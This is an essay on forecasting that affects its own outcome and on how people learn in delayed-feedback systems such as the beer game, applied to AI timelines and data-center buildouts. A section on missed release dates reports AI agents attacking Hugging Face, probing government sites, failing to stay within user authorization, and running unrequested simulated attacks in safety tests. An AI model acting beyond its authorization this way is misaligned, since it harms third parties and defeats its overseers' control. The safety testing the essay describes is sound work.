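*θ* is the model or forecast that someone uses, *z* is what happens, and ℓ measures how wrong the forecast was. E is the average of that error over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, *D*. In ordinary forecasting, *D* is the same whatever anyone predicts. Here it is written *D*(*θ*) because the probabilities depend on the forecast.

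Two invented examples show what this does to a forecaster's record. In the first, people take precautions against an accident when they hear a warning. The chance of the accident is 80% if forecasters call it impossible, and falls steadily to 20% as they approach certainty that it will happen. In the second, investors put money into a technology when they hear that a breakthrough is near. The chance of the breakthrough rises from 20% to 80% in the same way. The table gives the expected Brier score, where lower is better:

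| Stated probability | Chance of accident | Brier score | Chance of breakthrough | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.80 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 32% | 0.45 | 68% | 0.23 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.80 | 80% | 0.20 |

In the accident example, 50% is the only forecast that equals the probability of an accident after people hear it. A forecaster who understood the situation perfectly would say 50% and score 0.25, the same as someone who says 50% about every coin toss. A forecaster who said 80%, which is correct if nobody hears the warning, would score much worse, even though it may be the warning people needed.

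In the breakthrough example, 50% is again the only forecast that matches its consequences, but a forecaster can score better by claiming certainty in either direction, because the claim makes the outcome more predictable. If we judged these forecasters by their scores, we would prefer the ones who exaggerate.

### Forecasts about AI

Forecasts about AI could feed back in both ways. Nobody knows the value of *b*, and its sign might differ between forecasts.

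Someone who warns that an AI system will cause a disaster is like a neighbor who warns you that your pipes will freeze. If you leave the taps dripping overnight and the pipes are fine in the morning, you can't tell whether the neighbor saved you from a flood or worries too much. You would learn more from an empty house next door with the same pipes, where nobody left the taps dripping.

A forecast of rapid progress can instead attract the money that makes it true. Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware report from that year ("Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%..."). Much of that money pays for data centers, and a company that expects AI to advance quickly has a reason to build more of them. The companies also build because today's customers are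 paying, so the total doesn't measure how much forecasts matter. Money also can't buy an advance that nobody knows how to make, so *b* should be well below the share market's 20/21 for at least some forecasts.

Some forecasters can influence whether their own predictions come true. OpenAI wrote in "Research acceleration" (September 2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a plan as much as a forecast. If OpenAI succeeds, that will be evidence that it can organize its work around a date, but weaker evidence that it can predict progress it doesn't control.

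### A missed date can mean restraint

In the late summer of 2026, AI developers slowed some of their own work. Axios reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (August 2026) that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI added in "Path to Astra" (September 2026) that it had kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until August 28. Anthropic reported in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026) that it had paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

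OpenAI stopped more of its work in September 2026, as the Associated Press reported in "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites..." (September 2026). Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what its users had authorized, according to "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026).

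Suppose someone expected AI to progress quickly, and so predicted in July that OpenAI would release this model by the end of October. They will probably be wrong about the release. But the model exists and OpenAI is holding it back, so a missed date would be poor evidence that AI progressed more slowly than they expected.

It may still be evidence of a missing capability, depending on what they meant by progress. The failed tests have little to do with solving hard problems. But if they meant a system that can handle a company's accounts unsupervised, staying within limits is part of the job, and the model couldn't do that reliably.

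An AI capability can also exist before the public release of a model that has it. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model ("OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released", The Next Web, October 2026). OpenAI warned that results without a formal, machine-checked proof could contain errors. But if enough of the results are correct, a forecaster who watched only public releases would have underestimated what AI could already do.

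Restraint can also become an excuse. Someone whose forecast fails can always suggest that the developers are secretly holding something back, and a company with a disappointing model would rather say it is being careful than admit it is behind. Like the beer game players who blamed the customers, forecasters who accept this explanation whenever a date passes can keep believing in rapid progress whatever happens.

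### Forecasts with an "if"

A conditional forecast, which applies only if a stated condition holds, avoids part of this confusion. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, forecast what would happen if progress were as fast as technically feasible. If governments or developers slow development, a later arrival doesn't show the forecast was wrong.

But then nobody may ever be able to score it. On a strict reading, the condition failed almost at once, because OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September. On a looser reading, someone has to estimate how much the pauses delayed progress and allow for it. A two-week pause could delay progress by less than two weeks if the researchers spend it on other useful work, or if a competitor carries on.

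Even when the conditions are clear, many conditional forecasts can't be scored because their conditions never hold. If a person makes 20 conditional forecasts and each condition has a 20% chance of holding, they can expect to score about four. With long-range forecasts, they would also have to wait decades to score those four.

"If a developer doesn't pause" can mean that we observe the developer not pausing, or that something prevents it from pausing. Suppose 100 developers each train a model, and 50 of the models turn out to be dangerously capable. Developers usually notice this, so 40 of those 50 pause, while only five of the others do. Of the 55 developers who don't pause, ten have a dangerously capable model, so someone who observes that a developer didn't pause should put the chance that its model is dangerously capable at 10/55, or 18%. But if the government had forbidden all pauses,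 the chance would still be 50%, because a pause comes after the model is trained and doesn't change what the model can do.

An observer who looks only at developers who kept going would learn the first number and might mistake it for the second. A personnel manager who never finds out how the rejected candidates would have done has the same problem. A forecast for progress as fast as technically feasible seems to use the second kind of "if", because we imagine the pace rather than wait to see which developers keep it up. This makes the forecast more useful for deciding whether to pause, but harder to check.

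### Which records would separate the explanations?

When a forecast fails, people can invent a reason afterward. They have less freedom if the forecaster wrote down beforehand how the outcome would come about and what conditions had to hold, and if someone also kept a record of what people then did. For a model that doesn't appear by its predicted date, these records would differ as follows:

| Explanation | The mechanism the forecaster stated | The condition | The action taken |
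|---|---|---|---|
| The model wasn't good enough | Test scores stayed below the predicted level | Held: the developer worked at full speed | No pause, and no decision to withhold |
| The developer held back a capable model | Test scores reached the predicted level | Failed: the developer chose to wait | A dated decision to withhold, made after the tests |
| The warning itself led to the delay | The danger appeared in tests, as the forecaster had described | Failed: people acted on the warning | A decision that cites the warning and the precautions it led to |
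| Money or chips ran short | Spending or computing power fell below what the forecaster assumed | Failed, but not through restraint | Canceled orders or unfinished data centers |

Suppose a forecaster writes, "By October, this company will release a model that completes week-long programming projects, because it will double its computing power, and provided that it doesn't delay the release for safety reasons." If October passes without a release, an outsider can check whether the computing power doubled, whether the model completed the projects in tests, and whether the company delayed the release for safety. If the computing power doubled but the model failed the projects, the forecaster was wrong about the mechanism and can't blame a safety delay. Without the stated reason and condition, people would know the forecast was wrong but learn little from it.

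Part of such a record exists for the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, including a planned release date, the decision to withhold it and the reason. An outsider would also need to know what the model could do when it stayed within its limits, and whether those results came before the decision.

The third row of the table is the hardest to establish. A company may decide to wait for unrelated reasons and then cite a warning because doing so sounds responsible. Showing that the precautions prevented something also requires a case without them, like the empty house next door.

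Testers can sometimes create that case safely. Before the release of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute tested it with OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task, according to The Next Web's "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests" (September 2026). If no such attack follows the release, these results are a reason not to conclude that the danger was imaginary. The tests fill in one of the waiter's empty cells, though only in a simulation, which may differ from the real internet in important ways.

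Most of these records belong to the developers, who have an interest in how people read them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this (ANI, "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...", September 2026). These evaluators could date and store test results before a company decides whether to release a model, so that the company couldn't choose its explanation later.

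## Do practice and better feedback cure the problem?

Each of Sterman's beer game players played only once, so their results don't show whether practice would have helped. Researchers have tested this, along with two other things his results don't show: whether people who manage slow systems for a living do better, and whether beginners improve when someone explains the system to them.

### Five launches of a new product

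Paich and Sterman, in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* (1992; a version appeared in *Management Science* in 1993), tested the effect of practice on 122 MIT students, most of them studying for an MBA. Each student ran a simulated company launching a new product, and set its price and target production capacity every quarter for ten simulated years. They did this five times as homework and earned bonus points in proportion to their profits.

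In this market, recent buyers persuade other people to buy, so sales grow exponentially at first. But each new buyer leaves one fewer person to persuade, so sales eventually peak and then fall until people are buying only to replace worn-out products. New factory capacity takes a year to arrive on average, so the students had to order it well before the peak and stop ordering while sales were still rising.

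One student, whose overall profits were slightly better than average, guessed during his first launch that the market would top out at 300,000 units. When orders came in quickly, he raised his target to 500,000 and vowed never to add more. He made the same vow at 1 million and again at 1.5 million, then raised the target to 5 million. Orders peaked at 2.7 million, and his factory reached its largest size just as orders hit bottom. He wrote "fire the CEO" in his log, by then losing hundreds of millions of dollars.

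Paich and Sterman compared the students with a simple rule that aims for half the market:

target capacity = 0.5 × industry sales × (1 + growth)^2.88 × (backlog ÷ capacity)^0.83

*Growth* is the fractional rise in sales in the latest quarter, and *backlog* is the company's unfilled orders. The two exponents set how strongly the company reacts to each signal, and with an exponent of 0 it would ignore that signal. The rule assumes that growth will continue and ignores the coming bust. It also sets the price by adding a fixed markup to costs.

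This naive rule earned more than the student in 87% of the launches. The students improved, from an average of 13% of the rule's profit in their first launch to 63% in their fifth. But they had stopped improving by the fourth, and only 17% of them beat the rule in the fifth. Even the rule was far from the best possible, since a version that always had exactly the capacity it needed did much better.

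The researchers also varied how strong the feedback was. When word of mouth is strong and the product lasts for years, the boom is faster and the bust is deeper. In the mildest version, students made $605 million on average, compared with $922 million for the rule. In the harshest, they lost $121 million while the rule made $229 million.

If the students had been learning how booms work, they should have caught up most in the harsher versions, where there was more to gain from understanding. Paich and Sterman found no sign of this in their tests (*p*-values between 0.42 and 0.74). Profits varied so much that the tests could have missed a small effect, but the students' decisions also suggest they were learning something else.

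The researchers estimated each student's own exponents in every launch. Suppose sales have just grown by 20% and the backlog is one and a half times what the factory can make in a quarter. Using the average exponents, the two signals together would raise the capacity target by these amounts:

| | Exponent for growth | Exponent for backlog | Increase in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first launch | −0.06 | 0.18 | 6% |
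| Students, fifth launch | 0.09 | 0.43 | 21% |
| Simple rule | 2.88 | 0.83 | 137% |

The students learned to react to these signals, but only a little. They also came to pay less attention to current sales, and instead built a factory to match roughly how big they remembered the market being in earlier launches. Before the last launch, one student planned to build early for the sales that would remain after the boom, and then held capacity at about 2 million units while orders climbed past 5 million.

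This strategy raised profits because the number of potential customers was the same in every launch. Paich and Sterman point out that it would work much less well in a real company, whose next product might have a market of a very different size.

The conditions for learning were otherwise excellent. The results contained no noise and arrived right after each decision, and the students could take as long as they liked. They made nearly 200 sets of decisions, which would have taken 50 years in a real company.

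### Twenty games of beer

People improved more in a simpler task. In *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, Fu and Gonzalez had 20 people play the distributor in the beer game 20 times, placing 1,040 orders each. Computers played the other three positions and simply passed on the orders they received. Players' average cost fell from 372 in the first game to 153 in the eleventh and 91 in the twentieth.

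Half of the players said what they were thinking as they played. In the first game, they talked mostly about their own stock and the latest order from the wholesaler, and rarely about the beer already on its way (the supply line). By the last game, they mentioned the supply line about three times as often and had begun to plan ahead. So people can learn to take the supply line into account, which Sterman's players mostly didn't do.

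It is less certain what else they learned. In every game, demand rose from 4 cases to 8, returned to 4, fell to 2 and went back to 4. Fu and Gonzalez moved these changes by up to two weeks in either direction, so players couldn't memorize the exact weeks, but they could still learn that a fall would follow the rise. A player who remembered this would do well without understanding delays, much like the students who remembered the size of the market. Testing the players on a new pattern of demand would have helped show whether they understood delays or only remembered the old pattern.

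In a second experiment, Fu and Gonzalez removed from the screen most of the information that players didn't need, such as the other positions' stocks. Another 20 people averaged a cost of 218 in their first game, compared with 372 for the earlier group. By the twentieth game their average cost was 86, hardly better than the earlier group's 91. The clearer screen seems to have reduced the practice they needed without making them much better in the end.

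### Training a team

Practice may do less for a beer game team, because a player who understands the game still has to deal with three others who may not. In *Learning, communication, and the bullwhip effect*, Wu and Katok (2005) gave some players 20 weeks of practice in the position they would later play. Others practiced by ordering for all four positions in turn, and the rest had no practice. Everyone then had ten minutes to prepare for a 48-week game. Half the teams used the time to discuss strategy, while players on the other teams thought alone.

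As in Croson and Donohue's experiments, the 192 participants knew the range of customer demand in advance. Their screens also showed how much beer they had on order, so they didn't have to keep track of it. Orders still swung more widely further up the supply chain. Neither practice nor discussion alone was enough to stop this, but orders became much steadier when players had practiced in all four positions and could also talk.

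Three of the seven teams with both advantages came close to an excellent strategy. In this strategy, the retailer holds all the spare beer and orders four cases every week, which is what customers buy on average. The other three players order nothing until their own stock runs out, and then also order four cases every week. The players have to trust each other, because a wholesaler with no stock can't fill a surprise order. They also need a view of the whole chain, which they don't get from practicing in one position.

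Each group had only seven to nine teams, and the teams trained on the game they were about to play. The experiment therefore shows that a team can learn to run this supply chain, but not that its members would do better in another one.

### Do experienced managers do better?

Managers with long careers have had far more practice than anyone in these experiments. *The Experience Trap* (Sengupta, Abdel-Hamid and Van Wassenhove, 2008) tested hundreds of experienced managers on simulated software projects. The managers missed deadlines, went over budget and produced software full of defects. The paper concluded that learning breaks down for veterans in complex environments.

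They explained why in an article by INSEAD Knowledge, a publication of the business school where two of them taught. Luk Van Wassenhove described a manager with 20 projects at different stages, who makes fixes across them and loses track of what each fix did. Kishore Sengupta blamed unrealistic goals. Managers often know from the start that an estimate is unreliable, but the business culture discourages them from renegotiating it, even when they learn something new. A manager who misses an impossible deadline gets poor evidence about how well they ran the project.

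Experience may have helped even veterans who did poorly, because beginners might have done worse. *Results of Beer Game Trials Played by Natural Resource Managers versus Students* (Turner, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) compares the two groups using ten years of beer games from two American universities. At one, most players were managers in agriculture or conservation, generally with at least 15 years of experience. At the other, most were undergraduates.

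The agricultural managers' teams showed no sign of doing better than the student teams, although agricultural managers should know about delays. It takes at least a year to change hog production, three years to change the beef supply, and five to ten years to grow more apples. The managers' teams had an average cost of $4,988, compared with $3,623 for the student teams. The difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.42), and there were only six student teams, so this is weak evidence that the managers were worse.

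The average cost across both groups was $4,802, more than twice the $2,028 in Sterman's original experiment. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the games Sterman threw out tended to have higher costs. Turner and colleagues used a simulation to recalculate the costs from the players' orders, which let them keep 44 of their 64 teams. Their ten best teams averaged $1,278, well below Sterman's average but still about six times his benchmark of $204.

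Turner and colleagues suggest that the managers kept placing large orders because doing so had got them out of the shortage. After the factory players had recovered from the shortage, those on the managers' teams still ordered an average of 13.8 cases a week, although customers were buying only eight. Those on the student teams cut their orders to 5.2. But the managers were also about 22 years older than the students on average, so the researchers can't separate the effects of experience and age.

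The ranchers might still manage cattle very well. They played an unfamiliar game once, so the study tests whether experience with slow systems carries over to a new one, and it doesn't seem to have. The software managers' results are more troubling because they were tested on a simulation of their own line of work.

Sengupta (2015), in *Why relying on experience could actually harm your business*, recommends that managers improve their mental models and use evidence-based rules of thumb. In other words, he thinks they need a different kind of information more than extra years on the job.

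### Explanations and rules

A person learning to back up a car with a trailer can get three kinds of help, which Kopainsky and Saldarriaga (2012), in *Assessing understanding and learning about dynamic systems*, distinguish in their review of research on simulations:

- *Outcome feedback* is the result. The driver looks back and sees that the trailer is in the flower bed.
- *Cognitive feedback* explains the result. A friend says that turning the wheel left pushes the trailer to the right.
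- *Feedforward* is advice given before the action. The friend says to hold the bottom of the wheel and move that hand the way the trailer should go.

A driver who gets only outcome feedback knows that something went wrong but has to work out what. Feedforward advice may get the trailer into the driveway fastest, but the driver may not know what to do if it stops working.

Kopainsky and Saldarriaga conclude that outcome feedback alone doesn't work well in dynamic tasks. Showing people how the variables affect one another works reasonably well if they also get to practice. So does telling them which information to watch, though the evidence on this is mixed. Giving them a complete decision rule seems to work less well. Even after successful training, people remain far behind experts. The reviewers also warn that there are few studies and that most use different simulations, which makes the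 kinds of help hard to compare.

One of the earlier comparisons was a 1993 experiment by Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid. *Lessons from a long-term Beer Game dataset played by natural resource managers*, by Turner, Goodman and colleagues, lists it among the studies in which changing the information people received did not hurt their performance. In other studies on the list, people did somewhat better.

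### After the help stops

Langley (1995), in *Building Cognitive Feedback into a Microworld Learning Environment*, tested whether explanations keep helping people after they are withdrawn. In the study, 64 management students in London played six games in which they ran a group of oil producers for 25 simulated years. During the first three games, some students could read about how the variables affected one another, some could get help with choosing a decision rule, and some could use both. A control group saw only its results. Nobody had help in the last three games.

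The students with help did better at first, but by the sixth game the control group had almost caught up, largely because it kept improving while the others leveled off or slipped a little. The explanations may therefore have worked like the clearer screen in Fu and Gonzalez's experiment, by speeding people's progress to a level they would have reached anyway.

Students who had read about the variables kept up their average performance better than those who had received help with a rule. However, the share of the first group that beat Langley's benchmark fell from 56% in the third and fourth games to 35% in the sixth. With about 16 students in each group, that drop amounts to only three or four students.

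It was also a weak test of explanations, because the students hardly read them. Those who had help available spent an average of seven minutes on it in the first game and less than a minute and a half in the third, and some never opened it.

Later results were more encouraging. Kopainsky and Saldarriaga report that Langley and Morecroft found in 2004 that people who practiced with a map of causes and effects improved fastest, and continued to do well once they no longer had the map. In *A web-based feedback study on optimization-based training* (Engelhart, Funke and Sager, 2017), 94 people ran a simulated company for four rounds. Those who saw the best possible decisions during training knew more about how the company worked, and performed better once this feedback stopped. The feedback helped most when arrows on the screen showed the best decisions.

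Brehmer and Elg also showed participants correct solutions in their fire-fighting task, but the participants didn't improve. The arrows might explain the difference, or these participants may have had less reason to change because sending too many units did little harm.

### Does the learning last, and does it transfer?

Researchers have rarely tested whether people who learn how delays work still understand them a year later, or can recognize them in a different system. *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?* (O'Neill, Keith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies published between 2010 and 2024. Most of them measured learning within minutes or hours of the training.

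How researchers measure learning also affects what they can conclude. In 13 of the studies, they asked people to draw which variables affect which others, and compared the drawings with an expert's. They turned each drawing into a grid, with a row and a column for every variable and a mark wherever one affects another. People scored higher the more closely their marks matched the expert's. Different ways of scoring the same drawings can give conflicting results, so this method is less objective than it seems.

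Another 13 studies tested whether people could work out how a system would behave, with tasks like the department store problem. Only eight measured how well people made decisions, all in the laboratory, so O'Neill and colleagues found no field evidence on whether using these models improves real decisions. The review also relies on one person's classification of the studies, though that person checked each one twice.

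The reviewers emphasize that better performance doesn't prove better understanding. For example, the profits of Paich and Sterman's students rose almost fivefold relative to the rule, but the students still handled a strong boom badly. However, O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Shayne Gary and Robert Wood, who found that people can decide well with accurate knowledge of only a few key relationships.

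Paich and Sterman's experiment was also an easy test of transfer, because every launch had the same structure but a different strength of feedback. Students who couldn't apply what they learned from a mild boom to a strong one would probably find it even harder to apply lessons from selling products to managing a fishery. Kopainsky and Saldarriaga describe a 2005 experiment in which people received live explanations and then faced a new task with a similar structure. Their understanding improved, but not beyond what practice could eventually achieve.

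### When experience helped

The players who learned to count the supply line had a short delay, 20 attempts, and a pattern of demand that stayed nearly the same. Their orders also didn't affect demand. In the product launches, a student who cut prices and built factories quickly attracted customers sooner, which made the bust earlier and deeper. The students had to learn how the market worked while their own decisions were changing it.

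We can't be sure that this difference explains why the beer players learned more, because they also had four times as many attempts. Fifteen more launches might have taught the students something, although their profits had already leveled off. An experiment that gave people 20 launches and then changed the size of the market would make this clearer.

The order of practice may matter too. Kopainsky and Saldarriaga's review suggests that people learn well when they start with a simplified system and add complications gradually. Someone might first learn to fill a tank to a certain level, then do it with a slow valve, and then with other people also drawing water from the tank. This lets them learn the effect of each complication separately. Managers usually face all of these complications at once and can't practice on a simpler version of their company.

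Experience helped people least when they could get by with a remembered number or habit. The students remembered a market size that happened to stay the same, and the ranchers may have kept to an ordering habit that had just rescued them. Both had reason to trust what had worked. To question it, they would have needed to see it clearly fail or learn why it had worked before.

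## Do the findings carry over to forecasting AI?

None of these experiments asked anyone to forecast AI, so whether they apply depends on how similar the tasks are. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, went through Shanteau's list of the conditions under which experts do well. They found only one condition that was clearly favorable for people predicting when human-level AI will arrive, that everyone expects some errors. They were especially worried about feedback, because most AI experts never get any on these predictions.

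Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts had predicted similar dates. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a spreadsheet error, which both researchers now acknowledge. Their argument about feedback doesn't depend on this result.

Sempere (2023) makes a similar argument in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, based on experience in a forecasting group. People improve by predicting, checking the result and adjusting, but they can't do this many times if each result takes years.

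### Comparing the tasks

| | In the experiments | Forecasting AI decades ahead | Compared with the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of delay | Seconds or minutes of real time | Years or decades | Harder |
| Knowledge of the delay | Players often knew it, but fire chiefs had to infer it | The forecaster has to estimate it | Harder |
| Noise | Little or none in many tasks | Low for some trends, high for breakthroughs | Mixed |
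| Repetition | 5 product launches, 20 beer games or 60 fires | One history | Harder |
| Stability | The rules stay the same | Methods, companies and laws change | Harder |
| Influence on the system | Usually large | Small for most forecasters, large for AI companies | Easier for most |
| Explicit models | Few players had one, or time to build one | Forecasters have data, computers and months to think | Easier |

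Counting the rows wouldn't settle the question, because a good model could make up for several of the disadvantages.

How noisy AI progress is depends on whether it requires insight or only what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", meaning lots of hard work and money. Grind is fairly predictable because the efforts of many engineers average out, as they did in the steady improvement of computer chips. Insight is much harder to predict. Mathematicians, for example, rarely try to say when someone will prove a famous conjecture. A forecaster who expects AI to arrive through grind alone needs to show that no new insight is required.

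AI also changes more than a simulated factory does. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that large language models didn't exist nine years earlier. Anyone learning to forecast AI before then was studying a rather different technology.

Most forecasters have little influence on what they forecast, which is an advantage. Diehl's players did best when their production had no effect on sales, and a hobbyist's forecast for 2045 probably won't affect 2045. But the hobbyist also can't change something and see what happens.

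### The timeline is the delay

In simulations by Rahmandad and colleagues, learners did well when they knew how long their actions took to have an effect. People who forecast AI timelines can't start out knowing the delay, because they are trying to estimate it.

Rahmandad and colleagues give the example of a plant manager who expects an improvement program to raise production after three months. The program takes about a year to do so, and the manager decides too early that it doesn't work. Someone who expects current AI methods to produce human-level AI within ten years could make the same mistake. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by then, either the methods can't produce it or they need more time.

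Suppose Anna and Ben each see a 50% chance that current methods can produce human-level AI at all. If they can, Anna thinks it will arrive within ten years, while Ben thinks it will arrive within forty. Both consider every moment in their period equally likely. After *t* years without human-level AI, someone who allows a maximum of *T* years should put the chance that the methods work at:

(1 − *t*/*T*) / (2 − *t*/*T*)

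| | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (*T* = 10) | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Ben (*T* = 40) | 50% | 47% | 43% |

Both reason correctly from their own assumptions. But if the true delay is 15 years, Anna gives up on the methods five years before they succeed.

The ten-year wait also provides little evidence about whose assumption was better. Anna had given a 50% chance of seeing nothing in ten years, and Ben had given 87.5%, so seeing nothing favors Ben by only 1.75 to one.

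Anna and Ben might also disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived, whereas a plant manager can count what the factory produces. Sempere reports that a colleague knew of at least five definitions of human-level AI. Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountain, which looks distinct from below but has no clear edge when hikers reach it. He notes that a piece in *Nature* had already argued that existing systems qualify.

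### Forecasters can change their minds

The simulated learners could never revise their belief about the delay, but forecasters often revise theirs without waiting for human-level AI to arrive. Ord describes how, in only five years, the average forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell from about 50 years until human-level AI to about five. Since 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI soon, has moved his forecast later, and Ege Erdil, known for expecting it late, has moved his earlier.

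This differs from the simulation, but people can revise a forecast without improving it. The Metaculus forecasters moved the expected date about 40 years earlier. They had learned something about AI in the meantime, but they hadn't seen the outcome that would show how much closer the new date was to the truth.

Forecasters also have less data than a person in the simulated factory, who could check each possible delay against up to 240 periods of results. Human-level AI has never arrived before, so forecasters have to use shorter delays, such as the time it took to reach lesser milestones, and these may not be relevant.

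Other people's reactions can make matters worse. Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. According to Ord, it was meant as an illustration, but the media often reported it as a firm prediction. In the forecast that Ord reproduces, Kokotajlo gives a 27% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2028, and a 10% chance that this will take more than 25 years. If 2028 passes without such AI, many people will think he was wrong, even though he gave that outcome a 73% chance. A forecaster who wants to avoid embarrassment might learn to name later dates, whatever the evidence.

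### Data centers on order

AI companies have a supply line too, including the chips they have ordered, the power they have contracted for, and the data centers they are building. According to Epoch AI's research page *AI data centers*, investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US economic output in early 2026, up from 0.7% before the AI boom. In June, Epoch AI expected that five large technology companies would soon invest more cash than their operations brought in.

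Projects planned as of the start of 2026 could add more than 20 gigawatts of capacity worldwide, according to an industry source cited by Quartz (2026). For comparison, Epoch AI puts New York City's peak demand at 11 gigawatts. The 20-gigawatt figure describes plans and spending, and only part of it is a firm commitment.

Even the largest data centers can go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster who looked only at running data centers would therefore miss most of what will open next year. Suppose data centers always open two years after construction starts. At first, 5 gigawatts are running, and companies have started 1 gigawatt in each of the past two years:

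| Year | Started (GW) | Opened (GW) | Running at year's end (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 21 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 27 |

At the end of year 3, a forecaster who assumes that the latest increase will continue predicts 13 gigawatts for the end of year 5, but the real figure is 21. At the end of year 5, the same method predicts 37 for year 7, but the real figure is 27. The forecaster underestimates growth while the boom is building, then overestimates it after companies have cut back. Adding the unfinished data centers to the running ones gives the right answer both times.

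This forecaster and a beer game player who orders too much make different mistakes, but both overlook what is already on its way. If AI companies do the same when they decide how much to build, they could end up with a glut.

### How much of the supply line can people see?

Developers can see more of this supply line than Sterman's players could see of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced an open database that uses satellite images and permits to track data center construction. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Developers who once knew only about their own projects can now look up many of their competitors' projects.

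Forecasters already use this information. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* projected that the record for computing capacity at a single site would return to its earlier trend in late 2027 or early 2028, when two large data centers in the United States should be finished. Someone who only extended the trend would have missed the pause before then.

But the list of planned data centers can be misleading. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes "phantom data centers", whose developers request electricity without firm plans to build. Existing sites can also change purpose. Meta's Prometheus began as a conventional data center in 2017, and Meta repurposed it for AI in 2025. GlobeSt expected the site's power to grow from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 by late 2026, so anyone counting only new sites would have missed about a gigawatt of expected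 growth.

Some commitments are more reliable than others. In November 2025, Virginia regulators approved rules that make affected large customers pay for at least 85% of the grid capacity they contract for, according to Quartz. A company subject to those rules has good reason to reserve only the capacity it plans to use.

Seeing the supply line also doesn't guarantee that people will use it properly. Wu and Katok's players could see how much beer they had on order, and their orders still swung widely. Even a perfect count of unfinished data centers would only show how much computing power is coming, not whether researchers are close to an insight that the next advance may need.

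### Most of the participants were steering

Most people in these experiments had to control something, while most AI forecasters only predict. This is a good reason not to apply the laboratory numbers directly. The average beer game player counted about a third of the supply line, but that doesn't mean forecasters count a third of the data centers under construction. The finding is more relevant to the companies placing the orders.

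Other findings don't depend on participants controlling the system. The students looking at the department store graph and the people who underestimated exponential growth controlled nothing, and participants in the artificial share markets only made predictions. These experiments are closer to AI forecasting, although they lacked its long delays.

### They were mostly beginners

Many participants were students who spent an hour or two on an unfamiliar task, but someone who has followed AI for twenty years may not be more accurate. Natural resource managers did no better than students in the beer game, and experienced software managers struggled with simulations of their own work.

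AI forecasters may also be less experienced than they seem. Sempere says that forecasting platforms pay little or nothing, so most people forecast as a hobby and many leave as their careers advance. Some scoring systems reward them for answering many questions, which leaves little time for each. Sempere also quotes the writer Dan Luu, who reviewed past predictions and found that the more accurate predictors knew their subjects deeply and tended to learn from their mistakes. The inaccurate ones picked out a few successes to promote their next predictions.

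The best evidence against pessimism about forecasting AI comes from a survey of AI experts. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares their forecasts for 32 specific milestones with what happened, and judges them "just right" overall. So experts can forecast some AI progress reasonably well without decades of practice. Individual forecasts may be less accurate than the overall result suggests, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in a group. According to the article, it is also hard to say exactly when AI first reached a milestone.

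### A community can learn what one person can't

A forecaster may retire before a thirty-year forecast resolves, but other people can still learn from the record. Metaculus examined 152 of its AI questions that had resolved. According to Open Philanthropy, its forecasters did significantly better than chance, though worse than on the site's questions in general.

A community also learns by deciding whom to trust, and quick results can lead it to trust the wrong people. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Suppose one forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%. After 49 years without a catastrophe, the first has a total Brier score of 49 × 0.02², or about 0.02, while the second has a perfect score of 0. If the catastrophe comes in year 50, the first forecaster's total rises to 0.98 and the second's to 1.

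So the better forecaster is behind for 49 years and then takes a tiny lead. A community that trusted whoever had the best score would have trusted the worse forecaster for those 49 years. Similarly, people who forecast next year's events can learn that things usually change slowly, which may be a bad rule for forecasting the next thirty years.

Choosing forecasters with good short-term records doesn't settle disagreements about AI either. Sempere's group, Samotsvety, expected more transformative change from AI than the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of existential risk.

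### Forecasters can reason

The best objection to comparing AI forecasting with laboratory learning is that a person with a good theory doesn't have to learn by trial and error. In 1705, Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return around the end of 1758. He died in 1742, so he never learned that he was right, but he didn't need that feedback because he could compare three earlier appearances of the comet and had a theory of gravity that worked for the planets.

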